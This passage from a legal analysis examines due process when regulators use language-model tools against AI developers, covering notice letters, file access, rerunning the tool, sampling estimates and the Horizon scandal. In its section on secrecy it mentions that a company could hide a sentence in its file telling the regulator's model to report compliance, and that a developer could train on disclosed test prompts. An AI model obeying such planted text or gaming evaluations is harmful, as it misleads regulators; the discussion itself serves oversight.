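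A large AI developer will rarely miss a regulator's letter, and a fine does not harm it the way losing wages harms a family that lives on them. But a five-person company may well have given the regulator the email address of someone who has since left. A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint an authorised representative there, although providers of many open-source models are exempt. When a small open-source developer is exempt, the AI Office should check that someone has read the letter before the 21 days run out.

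### Notices that leave out the reason

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, used a computer system to decide who still qualified for public health insurance. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge found after a trial that the programme had violated both the Medicaid Act and due process. The system did not consider every ground for eligibility, and the notices did not properly explain why coverage was ending. TennCare also refused hearings to people who had not raised what it called a valid factual dispute, which is hard to do without knowing which facts the agency relied on.

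The ruling protects people who could lose medical care, so Brackwater could not expect a judge to treat its case as equally urgent. The ruling's reasoning still applies, because a company that receives only the conclusion has to guess what to rebut.

### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

The AI developer Anthropic raised the lack of notice in a 2026 dispute that appears not to have involved any automated tool. The company had sought assurances that its Claude model would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

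In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before that court. She found that Anthropic was likely to succeed on its claims that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and had denied it due process by giving it no advance notice and no chance to respond. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the same court ruled in August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

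Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law behind the designation normally gives a company notice and 30 days to object, but it lets an agency act first and hear the company afterwards when there is an urgent national security need. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

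An ordinary regulator could not easily use the Washington ruling to justify skipping notice. That ruling concerned defence procurement, where courts give the government unusual latitude, and a missing chapter in Brackwater's file is not a security emergency. Even in a security case, *Ralls* (2014), the same appeals court held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before depriving it of its wind farms. The March ruling is more useful to a developer because it shows that a judge may take the lack of notice seriously even when the company is rich and well advised. But it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and does not bind other courts.

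### Two letters to Brackwater

The regulator's official has now read the file, or at least the 200 pages that the upload system kept, and has found no evaluation results either. An inadequate letter would look like this:

> We have reviewed your technical documentation and found that it does not comply with Article 53 of the AI Act. You may send observations within 21 days. If you do not reply, we will decide based on the information we hold.

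Brackwater can't tell from this which part of a long file is wrong. It may spend three weeks defending its description of the training data and never mention page 212. The last sentence also hints at the mistake that Michigan made with silence. A better letter costs the regulator perhaps half an hour more:

> Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires your technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. We found none in the copy you uploaded on 2 September, which has 200 pages and ends partway through section 14. A language-model tool first identified this gap, and an official then read all 200 pages and agreed. We therefore provisionally consider that you have not drawn up this part of the documentation. If the results exist, please send them or tell us where they are, and let us know if our copy is incomplete. You have until 11 January and can ask for more time. We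 will telephone you if we have not heard by 4 January, and we will not treat silence as an admission. If we confirm the breach, we may impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Brackwater's staff will see the page count and immediately know what happened. The official's check repeated the tool's error because both relied on the same shortened copy, and the mistake was discovered only because of the letter.

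The sentence about the tool follows the ACUS advice to disclose a tool that gave a meaningful basis for an action. By this stage the agency could argue that the official's reading was the real basis. That argument would be hard to make about the first request for information, which the agency sent only because of the flag, so that is the natural time to mention the tool. The AI Act contains no equivalent instruction to the AI Office, but disclosure would still be sensible there, because a developer that knows software analyzed its file will know to check whether the software had the complete file.

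## Disclosing the tool and its data to the developer

Once Brackwater learns that a language model read its file, it will want to see the prompt, the output and the tool's error rate. Courts have decided several disputes of this kind, and in two of the most important, a large company with its own economists asked to see the calculation. Those two cases are better guides for an AI developer than the welfare cases because the judges ordered disclosure even though the companies were not vulnerable.

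### UPS and the model that changed

On 30 January 2013 the European Commission prohibited UPS from buying TNT Express, a rival parcel company, mainly because a statistical model predicted higher prices in most of the 15 countries where the Commission saw a problem. The Commission had shown UPS an earlier version of the model, then changed it without asking UPS for comments.

According to PYMNTS's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment In Case C-265/17 P*, the version of the model UPS saw used only a continuous variable, which can take any value on a scale. The final version used a discrete variable, which moves in steps, to estimate how losing a competitor affects prices, and a continuous one to predict the merger's effect. Nothing in the Commission's file showed that it had discussed the change with UPS.

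The EU's General Court annulled the European Commission's prohibition of the UPS merger in 2017. In *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed, holding that a company must be able to comment on every factor on which the Commission intends to base its decision, including the methods behind a model. The judges accepted that merger control has to move quickly, but held that the Commission could not change the substance of its model after sending its objections without showing UPS the change. UPS only had to show that it had lost a chance to defend itself better, "even if that chance is slight", not that the Commission would otherwise have decided differently.

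An AI Office official could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the preliminary findings cite a language model's output, and Brackwater replies. The official then runs the file through a newer model with a better prompt and cites that result in the decision. Brackwater should see the new prompt and output and have time to answer, even if both models reached the same conclusion.

The judgment covers only what the Commission intends to base its decision on. If an official read the file and the decision relies on that reading, the Commission would certainly use this limit to argue that the tool is no more part of its case than a search box. The judgment also concerned a merger, where a model carries unusual weight because the Commission has to forecast prices. Brackwater could reply that a company facing a fine needs its rights of defence at least as much as one seeking approval for a purchase.

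UPS received no compensation after its win. FedEx bought TNT instead, and UPS sued the Commission for €1.742 billion, mostly for cost savings that the merger would have produced. The General Court accepted that withholding the final model was a sufficiently serious breach, one of the conditions for claiming damages from the EU, but found that the breach had not caused the losses. UPS had announced on 14 January 2013, more than two weeks before the formal decision, that it was giving up the deal, and it owed TNT a €200 million termination fee under their own contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed UPS's appeal in *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2023). A developer that withdraws its model from the EU after preliminary findings but before a decision could weaken a later damages claim in the same way.

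### Eisai and the working copy

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the health service in England on which treatments were worth their cost. It relied on a cost-effectiveness model to recommend limited use of an Alzheimer's drug made by Eisai, and gave the company a read-only copy of the model. Eisai could see the formulas and data but could not test how changing an assumption affected the result.

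In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that it was unfair for NICE to give Eisai only a read-only version of its model. LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* reports the court's reasoning that the model was central to the appraisal and that Eisai needed a working version to criticise it properly. NICE had objected that disclosure would add two or three months and that the university that built the model owned it. The judges answered that public money had paid for the model and that NICE had already shared the read-only version under promises of confidentiality. They also said that a court should be "very slow to allow administrative considerations" to block a release that fairness requires. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE failed to get permission to appeal to the House of Lords and accepted that it must release working models on request.

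Being able to run a tool, and not just read it, matters more when the tool is a language model than when it is a spreadsheet. An economist with enough time can work through a spreadsheet's formulas by hand, but nobody can tell from a prompt what the model would have produced from a complete file. To find out, Brackwater has to restore the missing pages and run the tool again.

NICE was consulting on guidance and had not accused Eisai of anything. That difference probably helps an accused developer in common-law countries, since fairness usually requires more before a penalty than before a recommendation. The judgment doesn't bind EU or American courts.

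### Owner-Operator and hour 17

In 2005 the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration kept a rule that let truck drivers spend 11 hours a day at the wheel, an hour more than the old limit, and restart their weekly hours after 34 hours off duty. It justified both provisions with a model of crash risk. In the underlying data, the driver was tired in 4.4 per cent of fatal truck crashes in the tenth hour of driving and 9.6 per cent of those in the eleventh.

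The agency fitted a smooth curve to those figures. It had only one combined figure, 25 per cent, for all crashes in the thirteenth hour or later, and it plotted that figure at hour 17. Placing the highest point so far to the right made the curve climb later, which pulled the estimate for hour 11 well below the real figure. In the finished model, the risk in the eleventh hour was only about 30 per cent higher than in the tenth. If the agency had plotted the point at hour 13, the curve would have come close to the data.

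Nobody outside the agency could see this until it published the final rule. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down both provisions. It held that the agency had to open the most critical factual material to public comment and had never explained why it chose hour 17. At the hearing and in a later letter, the agency's lawyer said that 17 was roughly the average driving time in those later crashes. The judges refused to rely on this explanation because the agency had not given it when it made the rule. An AI regulator that first explains its flagging threshold in court can expect judges to reject the explanation for the same reason.

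The consumer group Public Citizen won the argument about the model. The case is named after a drivers' association that lost a separate challenge.

American courts ask more of the complaining party than the EU court asked of UPS. The party must identify the undisclosed parts it objects to, explain how it would have answered them, and show that its answer would have been a credible challenge. Brackwater can do that by pointing to page 212, but a developer that only wants to inspect the tool generally probably can't. The ruling also concerned a general rule for a whole industry, which an agency must open to public comment, while enforcement against one company follows other procedures. Even a successful challenge may only lead the agency to try again. The agency put both provisions back before the end of 2007, and the D.C. Circuit (2013) described its earlier ruling as resting on "two technical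 shortcomings".

### Houston's teachers and the expert who kept her data

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. SAS treated the method as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district conceded that teachers could not verify or replicate their scores with the information it gave them. It had also told staff that it would not rerun the analysis to correct an error in one teacher's score, partly because doing so could change every other teacher's score.

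The federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. He wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, and that the remedy would be to overturn the policy of basing high-stakes decisions on them. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The ruling came before trial and binds no other court, and teachers defending their jobs get more sympathy than a company defending its revenue. Still, the court was concerned with whether teachers could verify their scores, and a secret score is as hard for Brackwater to check as for a teacher. But Houston used the score itself as a reason for dismissal. If a regulator instead points to a missing chapter, the developer can check that without seeing any software.

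*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) is the best precedent for agencies that resist disclosure. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits. A job-market expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could do. She said that some of her figures came from her own surveys, but she declined to give the surveys to Biestek's lawyer because they were in confidential client files. The US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony. Courts uphold an agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, which is a low standard. Testimony from an expert with good credentials and a sensible explanation may meet it even if she withholds her data. The Court added that a refusal could still count against an expert in a particular case.

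A regulator could therefore argue that an experienced analyst's testimony about the tool is enough even if the prompt stays secret. The argument has two weaknesses. First, Biestek's lawyer could question the expert about how she reached her numbers, but nobody can usefully cross-examine a language model, because its account of why it flagged a file is only more output. The official who ran it can answer questions only about what they typed and read. Second, the Court was describing Social Security hearings, which are deliberately informal. In a federal lawsuit, an expert's report must include the facts or data the expert considered, and the FTC's rules for its own hearings contain a similar requirement. *Biestek* helps most where an agency decides cases informally and a court then reviews its findings, and few enforcement actions against AI developers in the United States will take that form.

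### Access to the file in the EU

Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, set out how developers of general-purpose models get access to the Commission's file. In Brackwater's case, the steps would be as follows.

1. Brackwater asks for access, which it can do only after the preliminary findings arrive.
2. The Commission gives Brackwater every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out.
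3. Brackwater names a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The Commission adopts a decision on the terms and lets these people see the rest of the file without redactions, either electronically or at its own premises.
4. Within a week of getting access, the outside advisers may ask for a version of a document that Brackwater's own staff can read, or for more outside people to join them. They have to show that this is indispensable to Brackwater's right to be heard, and the Commission grants such requests only exceptionally.
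5. If the Commission thinks a request is justified, it asks the company that supplied the document to agree. If that company refuses, the Commission decides the terms.

Lawyers call the arrangement in step 3 a confidentiality ring. The advisers may not work for Brackwater or tell it what they read. If an adviser takes a job with Brackwater or a competitor within three years of the investigation ending, both the adviser and Brackwater must report it. English patent courts have used similar "clubs" for decades, and a judgment published by The National Archives traces them to a 1975 Court of Appeal case.

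In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the ring if the likely harm to the document's supplier outweighs its importance to the defence. It can also provide redacted documents instead of using the ring when the full procedure would cause disproportionate delay.

Article 9 addresses companies that mark everything confidential. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim document by document, provide a redacted version, and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose material despite a confidentiality claim, the company has a week to object. After an objection, the Commission must wait at least another week from the date it notifies its decision.

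These periods can use up the 21 days that the Commission may set for Brackwater's reply. Suppose it takes a week to settle the terms and let the advisers in. On their first day of access, the advisers ask for a document that Brackwater's engineers need to see, and the supplier objects on the seventh day. Even if the Commission overrules the objection at once, the document arrives on day 21 and Brackwater has no time to use it. A developer should ask for an extension when it asks for the file.

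The ring also excludes the engineers who built the model, who are often the people most likely to see why a test prompt misfired. An outside expert can rerun the test and notice an odd result, but is not allowed to describe the prompt to an engineer who could explain the result. The advisers would have to identify the few prompts that matter and ask for versions that the engineer can read.

Article 75d of the AI Act provides for "negotiated disclosure" for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The company and the Office try to agree on terms, and the Office decides if they cannot agree. The draft rules of 12 October 2026 would add detail, and Rijo reports that they would let these companies see the file only through outside advisers. No report of their adoption had appeared by 6 December.

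### Are the prompts and logs internal documents?

Both sets of EU rules exclude the regulator's internal documents from the file, but neither defines the term. The Commission will be tempted to treat everything about its tool as internal, because a prompt looks like an instruction to an assistant and an output looks like the assistant's draft memo, which a company has never had a right to read.

The Commission's own practice in competition cases, however, favors disclosure. Its 2005 notice on access to the file treats officials' drafts, opinions and notes as internal, but gives companies the results, terms of reference and methodology of any study the Commission ordered for the case. A test of Brackwater's model by an outside contractor is such a study. A run of a language model by the Commission's own staff is not quite one, but it resembles a study more than an opinion, and *UPS* concerned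 a model that the Commission itself used.

A sensible test is whether the Commission's case would lose support without the document. For an automated tool, this test gives roughly the following results, though no court has ruled on any of them.

| Document | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the findings quote | Evidence | Article 8 guarantees at least a redacted copy |
| Prompt, model version and settings behind that output | Evidence | They are the methodology, as in *UPS* |
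| Error rate for that kind of flag | Evidence if the findings rely on the flag | It determines how much the flag proves |
| Transcripts of tests on the developer's model | Evidence | They may be the only record of the test |
| Runs in which the tool passed the same file | Should go to the developer | They help the defence |
| Output that only led an official to open the file | Probably internal | The official's reading replaced it |
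| Abandoned drafts of the prompt, emails between officials | Internal | They record thinking, not results |

The transcripts matter most when the Commission has told the provider to switch off its logging, because the Commission's log is then the only record of the test. If the Commission withholds that log as internal, the provider has to defend itself without being able to read the conversation used against it. A court is unlikely to accept this when the Commission itself stopped the provider from keeping a record.

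Runs in which the tool passed the developer's file are the most likely to cause disclosure problems, because officials may not think of them as documents. If the tool flagged Brackwater in two runs out of five, the three passes are evidence in Brackwater's favour. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company denied a favourable document need only show that it could have used the document in its defence.

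The regulation also says that the exclusion does not stop the Commission from disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement. This lets the Commission take a log out of the internal category when the log helps its case, but the provision gives Brackwater no matching right when the log helps the defence. Article 41 of the Charter should prevent the worst use of this provision, in which the Commission cites the run that flagged the file and withholds the runs that didn't.

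In the United States, agencies would invoke the deliberative process privilege, which protects opinions and recommendations that officials give before a decision. It does not normally cover facts, so an agency would struggle to use it to withhold the tool's error rate.

### What a developer needs to rerun the tool

An agency that follows *Eisai* has to give the developer enough to rerun the tool with changes, including when the tool is a language model.

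- **Model version.** The agency should give the exact version, and the name of the company that hosts it. "A leading language model" is useless, because two versions a few months apart can answer differently.
- **Prompt.** The developer needs the whole text, including standing instructions, worked examples and any code that split the file into pieces or chose which passages the model saw.
- **Inputs.** The developer needs the file as the tool received it, after any conversion to plain text, with the page count. In Brackwater's case this item alone would reveal the mistake.
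- **Settings.** These include the temperature, any limit on length, the threshold for a flag, and the rule for combining several runs.
- **Full outputs.** The agency should hand over every run on the developer's file, including runs that it discarded.
- **Test results.** The developer needs the catch rate and the false positive rate for this kind of flag, and a description of the sample the agency measured them on.

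Rerunning the tool seldom produces identical text, so one different answer proves little. Suppose the agency says its tool flags files like Brackwater's nine times in ten. If the claim is true and Brackwater runs the tool 20 times on the same input, there is only about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer flags. A result that low would be good evidence that the agency has overstated the tool's consistency.

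A tool can be consistently wrong, so Brackwater learns more by adding the missing pages and running the tool again. If the flags disappear, the missing pages caused them.

The agency also has to be able to supply the model later. Companies that host language models retire old versions, sometimes within a year or two, while the Commission has at least five years to impose a fine. In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), a US federal appeals court ruled for two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use, because the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples before the controllers could get them retested. If an agency builds a case on a hosted model that is later retired, the developer may likewise be unable to retest the evidence. The agency can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

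### Reasons for secrecy

Agencies most often object that companies will game the tool by learning what it looks for, so that they pass its checks without complying with the law. The Dutch government made this argument about SyRI and lost, but the objection deserves a serious answer, which depends on what the tool does.

Disclosing the prompt of a tool that reads documents creates only a modest risk that companies will game it. The AI Act already lists what technical documentation must contain, so a company learns nothing from seeing that the prompt asks for evaluation results, and if it then adds them, it has complied. The risk is that a company will invent results or hide a sentence in the file telling the model to report that everything is in order. An official who opens the original file can catch the hidden sentence, and invented results are a problem whether or not the agency discloses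 the prompt. Brackwater would see the prompt only after sending its file, so it could game only the next year's check, and the agency can rewrite the prompt before then.

Disclosing tests of a model carries a particular risk, because a developer that has seen the prompts can train its model on them, and good tests are expensive to replace. The regulation limits this risk by allowing a company to use documents from the file only in the case and in related proceedings, but a breach would be hard to detect.

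Partial disclosure can often settle the dispute. In the earlier benchmark example, the model fell 70 refusals short of the pass mark. To show that scoring errors caused the failure, the developer would have to prove that at least 70 of the 120 recorded failures were actually refusals. Its outside expert could read ten of the 120, chosen at random. If 70 had been scored wrongly, the chance that all ten in the sample were scored correctly would be about one in 11,000. So if the expert finds no errors in the ten, the scoring argument fails, and the company has seen none of the requests. The expert must draw the sample, because an agency could choose its ten best examples. If the developer instead complains that the requests are unlike anything users write, the expert would have to read the whole set inside the confidentiality ring.

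A regulator can also refuse disclosure more easily at the start of a case than at the end. It can keep secret how it chose which files to open first, as the US tax authority does with its audit formula, provided it shows the developer everything it uses to prove the breach.

Vendors' trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold a tool, since the agency chose the vendor. Wisconsin's highest court did accept a secret risk score in *Loomis*, but the Houston case shows what an agency risks by relying on one. A developer rarely needs the vendor's most valuable secrets. It needs to use the same version of the model that the agency used, which a vendor can usually allow without handing over the weights. The agency's prompt and settings belong to the agency, not the vendor.

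NICE ran into the problem again after *Eisai*. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (National Archives), NICE explained that it would have liked to disclose another model and its data but had promised the data's owner to keep them confidential. Under its *Guidelines for the release of company data into the public domain*, NICE will not accept that a model's structure is confidential, and anyone who submits a model agrees that the structure may become public. If someone challenges NICE for withholding data, the owner must promptly reconsider whether secrecy is still necessary, although NICE accepts the owner's answer. An AI regulator could put similar terms in its software contracts, and should add a right to let an accused company's experts run the tool.

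The strongest objection is to disclosing other companies' data, because those companies have done nothing to invite disclosure. The confidentiality ring suits a case where the tool compared Brackwater's file with the other 399. A developer must also ask for the documents properly and on time. The General Court rejected UPS's complaint that the Commission had withheld confidential FedEx documents, finding that UPS had not made the necessary requests to the hearing officer, an independent official who settles such disputes in competition and merger cases. The AI regulation does not mention a hearing officer, so a developer has to make its requests to the Commission itself.

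The agency can often avoid the problem by dropping the comparison with other providers' files. Article 53 sets out what each provider must document, and a file that meets those requirements doesn't breach the article because others are longer. If the agency can explain the breach only by pointing to 399 other files, it should doubt that a breach occurred.

People who report a company to the regulator also need protection, because an adviser in the confidentiality ring might recognise a whistleblower from the details of a complaint even with the name removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards on access to the file but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

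The confidentiality ring is expensive, and a five-person company may be unable to pay an outside lawyer and a technical expert to read a file at the Commission's premises. Brackwater shouldn't need them, because the prompt, the output and the 200-page copy contain nobody else's secrets. The Commission could attach all three to its preliminary findings.

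## Letting the developer contest the result

Once Brackwater has the prompt, the output and the 200-page copy, its staff can see what went wrong. They still have to raise an objection that the regulator must answer, and the evidence they need depends on the mistake they allege. The tool may have read the wrong input, tested the wrong version of a model, misinterpreted the rule, or given an answer that would change on a second run.

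### Grounds for attacking a flag

Brackwater's complaint is about the input. It has to show that page 212 existed when it uploaded the file on 2 September, because the regulator may suspect that someone wrote the page after the letter arrived. The European Commission's rules require a qualified electronic signature on documents that companies send digitally, and EU law requires such a signature to reveal any later change to the signed file. If the signature matches Brackwater's full version and fails on the 200-page copy, the regulator's copy is incomplete. The Commission's acknowledgement of receipt shows when it received the file.

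When an agency relies on a test of a model, the developer can object that the agency tested the wrong version. Developers often update a model without changing its name, and other companies host altered copies of open models, some of them retrained to refuse fewer requests. To support the objection, the developer needs release records showing which version it was serving on the day of the test, and the agency's record of when and where it sent the prompts. Winning this objection may only narrow the case. If the tested version was on sale until March, the score still counts for the months before March, and the update mainly affects the size of the fine.

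Lawyers can argue that a tool misreads the rule by comparing its prompt with the statute, without an engineer's help. A prompt that checks whether a file reports results on three public benchmarks, for example, tests for something Article 53 doesn't require. A well-known example from American discrimination law is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb that one group's selection rate is suspiciously low if it is less than four-fifths of another's. Software that picks 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women has a ratio of 75 per cent, so it fails. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) points out that the agency warns the rule may sometimes be inappropriate, but machine-learning researchers have relied on it so heavily that they often misstate the law. An enforcement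 tool that uses the four-fifths ratio as a pass mark will repeat their mistake.

The hardest ground to prove is that the test is unreliable. A high general error rate helps a developer only where the flag is most of the agency's evidence. It is more persuasive to show that the tool's answer on the flagged file depends on something irrelevant. For example, the developer can convert the file's tables to plain text, leave the content alone and run the tool 20 times on each version. If the number of flags falls from 18 to 3, the tool was reacting to the layout. The developer should tell the agency beforehand which changes it will try and report all the results, or officials will assume that it stopped when it got the answer it wanted.

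The missing pages are Brackwater's better argument because they undermine both the tool's flag and the official's reading. If Brackwater argued instead that only about a third of the tool's flags are right, the official could reply that a person read the file and agreed with this one.

### Who has to prove what

In a formal American agency hearing, the burden of proof falls on whoever asks for the order. The Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that an agency meets it by showing that its case is more likely true than not. In the EU, the Commission has to prove the breach. That burden stays with the agency, but the need to produce evidence can shift between the parties. Once the regulator points to an apparent gap in the file, Brackwater should produce the missing chapter or explain its absence, because otherwise the regulator's evidence may be enough to prove the breach.

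A plausible innocent explanation can be enough to defeat an agency's case that rests on inference. In the *Woodpulp* case (1993), the European Commission had inferred collusion because pulp producers announced similar prices at about the same time. The EU's Court of Justice commissioned its own expert reports, found that ordinary market forces could explain the pattern, and annulled most of the findings on that point. It held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation. A chapter missing from a developer's filing is also indirect evidence, and a broken upload could plausibly explain it.

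An agency will sometimes ask a court to presume that the tool's result is right unless the developer disproves it. Robodebt applied a presumption like this without any legal authority, while Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, lawfully applies a similar one.

### Medicare's estimates from a sample

Medicare's contractors pay most claims on first review and audit some providers later. Checking thousands of old claims one by one can cost more than it recovers, so auditors check a random sample and project the result onto the rest.

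The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991). Auditors sampled claims from three providers and projected the share of bad claims onto the rest. They demanded about $47,000 from Chaves County after reviewing 200 of more than 1,000 claims, $138,000 from an Albuquerque provider after reviewing 200 of more than 2,000, and over $1.5 million from one in Bayonne after reviewing 320 of more than 10,000. They had picked two of the providers allegedly because of a tip, and the third because it claimed far more than comparable providers. The auditors had to sample claims at random but could choose which providers to audit on other grounds.

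The providers argued that they had a right to a decision on each claim. A physician named Salazar had made a related argument in *Illinois Physicians Union v. Miller* (1982), whose text Justia publishes: an agency cannot presume overpayments in cases on which nobody has given evidence. She lost, and so did the home health providers. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the projection did not condemn any particular unread claim. It was an estimate of the total, presumed valid until the provider rebutted it, and the judges described several ways to do that:

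- The provider can contest any claim in the sample, which lowers the projection. These providers had done so with some success.
- It can attack the statistical method.
- It can draw its own random sample and show a lower rate of bad claims.
- It can prove so many of the unsampled claims valid that the estimate cannot be right.

The court admitted that the last option would be a "daunting burden" with thousands of claims, but thought that checking them all would be equally daunting for the agency. Applying *Mathews*, it found the risk of error fairly low if the sample was representative, and noted that the providers had never challenged the statistics at the proper time.

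An AI regulator should be careful about relying on *Chaves*. The judges called the providers' reading of the Medicare statute "close" and ruled for the agency because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation. *Loper Bright* ended that deference. Older rulings that relied on it still stand, but a new regulator would have to persuade a court that its own statute allows projection. Since 2003 Congress has let Medicare contractors project only where the level of payment error is sustained or high, or where attempts to educate the provider have failed.

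Medicare was also taking back money that providers should never have received, whereas a fine is meant to punish. American courts disagree about how far a sample can prove liability in fraud cases brought under the False Claims Act.

### From 200 outputs to 10 million

Suppose a regulator draws 200 outputs at random from the 10 million that a developer's chatbot produced last year and finds that 30 break a rule. The estimated violation rate is 15 per cent, which implies about 1.5 million violations.

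A different sample of 200 outputs would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of that variation, the standard error, is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200, or about 2.5 percentage points. For a one-sided 90 per cent lower bound, the auditor subtracts 1.28 standard errors, which gives about 11.8 per cent, or 1.18 million violations. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, the bound would fall below the true figure about nine times in ten.

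The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run Medicare, tell auditors in *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90 per cent confidence interval in most situations. The provider then very likely pays less than it owes, and the agency can recover a reasonable sum without the large sample it might need to defend the middle estimate. Auditors may demand the middle estimate when it is highly precise. The rule also gives auditors a reason to take bigger samples, since 300 violations in 2,000 outputs would raise the lower limit to about 14 per cent.

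The developer can start by contesting the 30 outputs that officials judged to be violations. If it shows that officials misjudged 6 of them, the rate falls to 12 per cent and the lower bound to about 9.1 per cent, or roughly 906,000 violations. Each output it clears lowers that total by about 45,000, so it is worth paying an expert to dispute every one.

All this assumes that people judged the 200 outputs. If a tool judged them, with the 90 per cent catch rate and 10 per cent false positive rate from the earlier example, it would flag 30 even if only 6.25 per cent of them broke the rule. About 19 of those flags would be false. The true total would be 625,000, little more than half of the supposedly cautious lower bound, because the bound accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for mistakes in scoring it. Officials should read all 200 outputs themselves, which takes a few days at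 most.

The outputs must also be drawn at random. CMS calls a sample a probability sample only if every unit in the target population has a known chance of selection, which should be above zero. Outputs from prompts that an agency writes to provoke failures don't qualify, because they were never among the 10 million. Suppose 200 such prompts produce 30 failures, but only one user request in 1,000 resembles them and the model never fails otherwise. Applying the 15% failure rate to all 10 million outputs would give 1.5 million violations, when the true total is 1,500. The 30 failures still show that the model can break the rule, which may be enough for a duty to guard against foreseeable misuse, but they can't be used to estimate the number of violations.

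To produce a count, the regulator needs the developer's logs, and both sides should agree on the year, model versions and customers those logs cover. A developer that holds the logs can easily draw its own sample, as *Chaves* allows, but it could also draw five samples and submit the most favorable one. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the random numbers used to draw the sample. When a provider does not supply the records for a sampled claim, CMS auditors treat the claim as an overpayment. An AI regulator shouldn't copy that rule unless the law required the developer to keep the missing logs.

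Errors in the count matter most where the penalty is per violation. At the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 maximum of $53,088 each, 1.18 million violations would total more than $62 billion. No court is likely to impose that, and the agency would first have to show that each output was a separate violation, but the figure would give the agency great leverage in settlement talks. EU fines depend on turnover, so the estimate would mainly affect how serious the breach looks.

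### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption in simple terms as "the computer is always right".

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that a computer that produced its evidence had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering bad data. The Post Office was among the organisations that had asked for repeal.

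The Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a faulty system.

Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for rebutting that presumption as low in principle. Once it is met, a prosecutor has to prove to the criminal standard that the evidence is reliable. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that a defendant is unlikely to get the evidence needed to meet the threshold without access to the system. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, sought records about Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010, but her defence never received the log, and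 a jury convicted her. The log emerged only in a civil claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters, in which the Post Office at first resisted handing it over. In December 2019 the judge in that claim found that Horizon's bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021 because of the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

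The home health providers in *Chaves* could rebut the estimate because they had their own patients' records. The sub-postmasters faced a similar presumption but had nothing to rebut it with. Brackwater can use its own records to dispute findings about its file, but it can't rebut a presumption about the tool itself without the material needed to rerun the tool. A court considering such a presumption should therefore ask whether the developer has received that material.

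The English presumption that computers operate correctly would also prove little about a language model, since a computer can operate correctly and still give a wrong answer. The regulator's tool was working normally when it flagged 38 compliant developers.

Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In February 2026 the charity JUSTICE urged Parliament, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), to set admissibility requirements for computer evidence. A redrafted amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), reached the House of Lords on 10 March. It would have ended the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, so the presumption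 survived. Lord Arbuthnot believed the minister would rather change the Criminal Procedure Rules.

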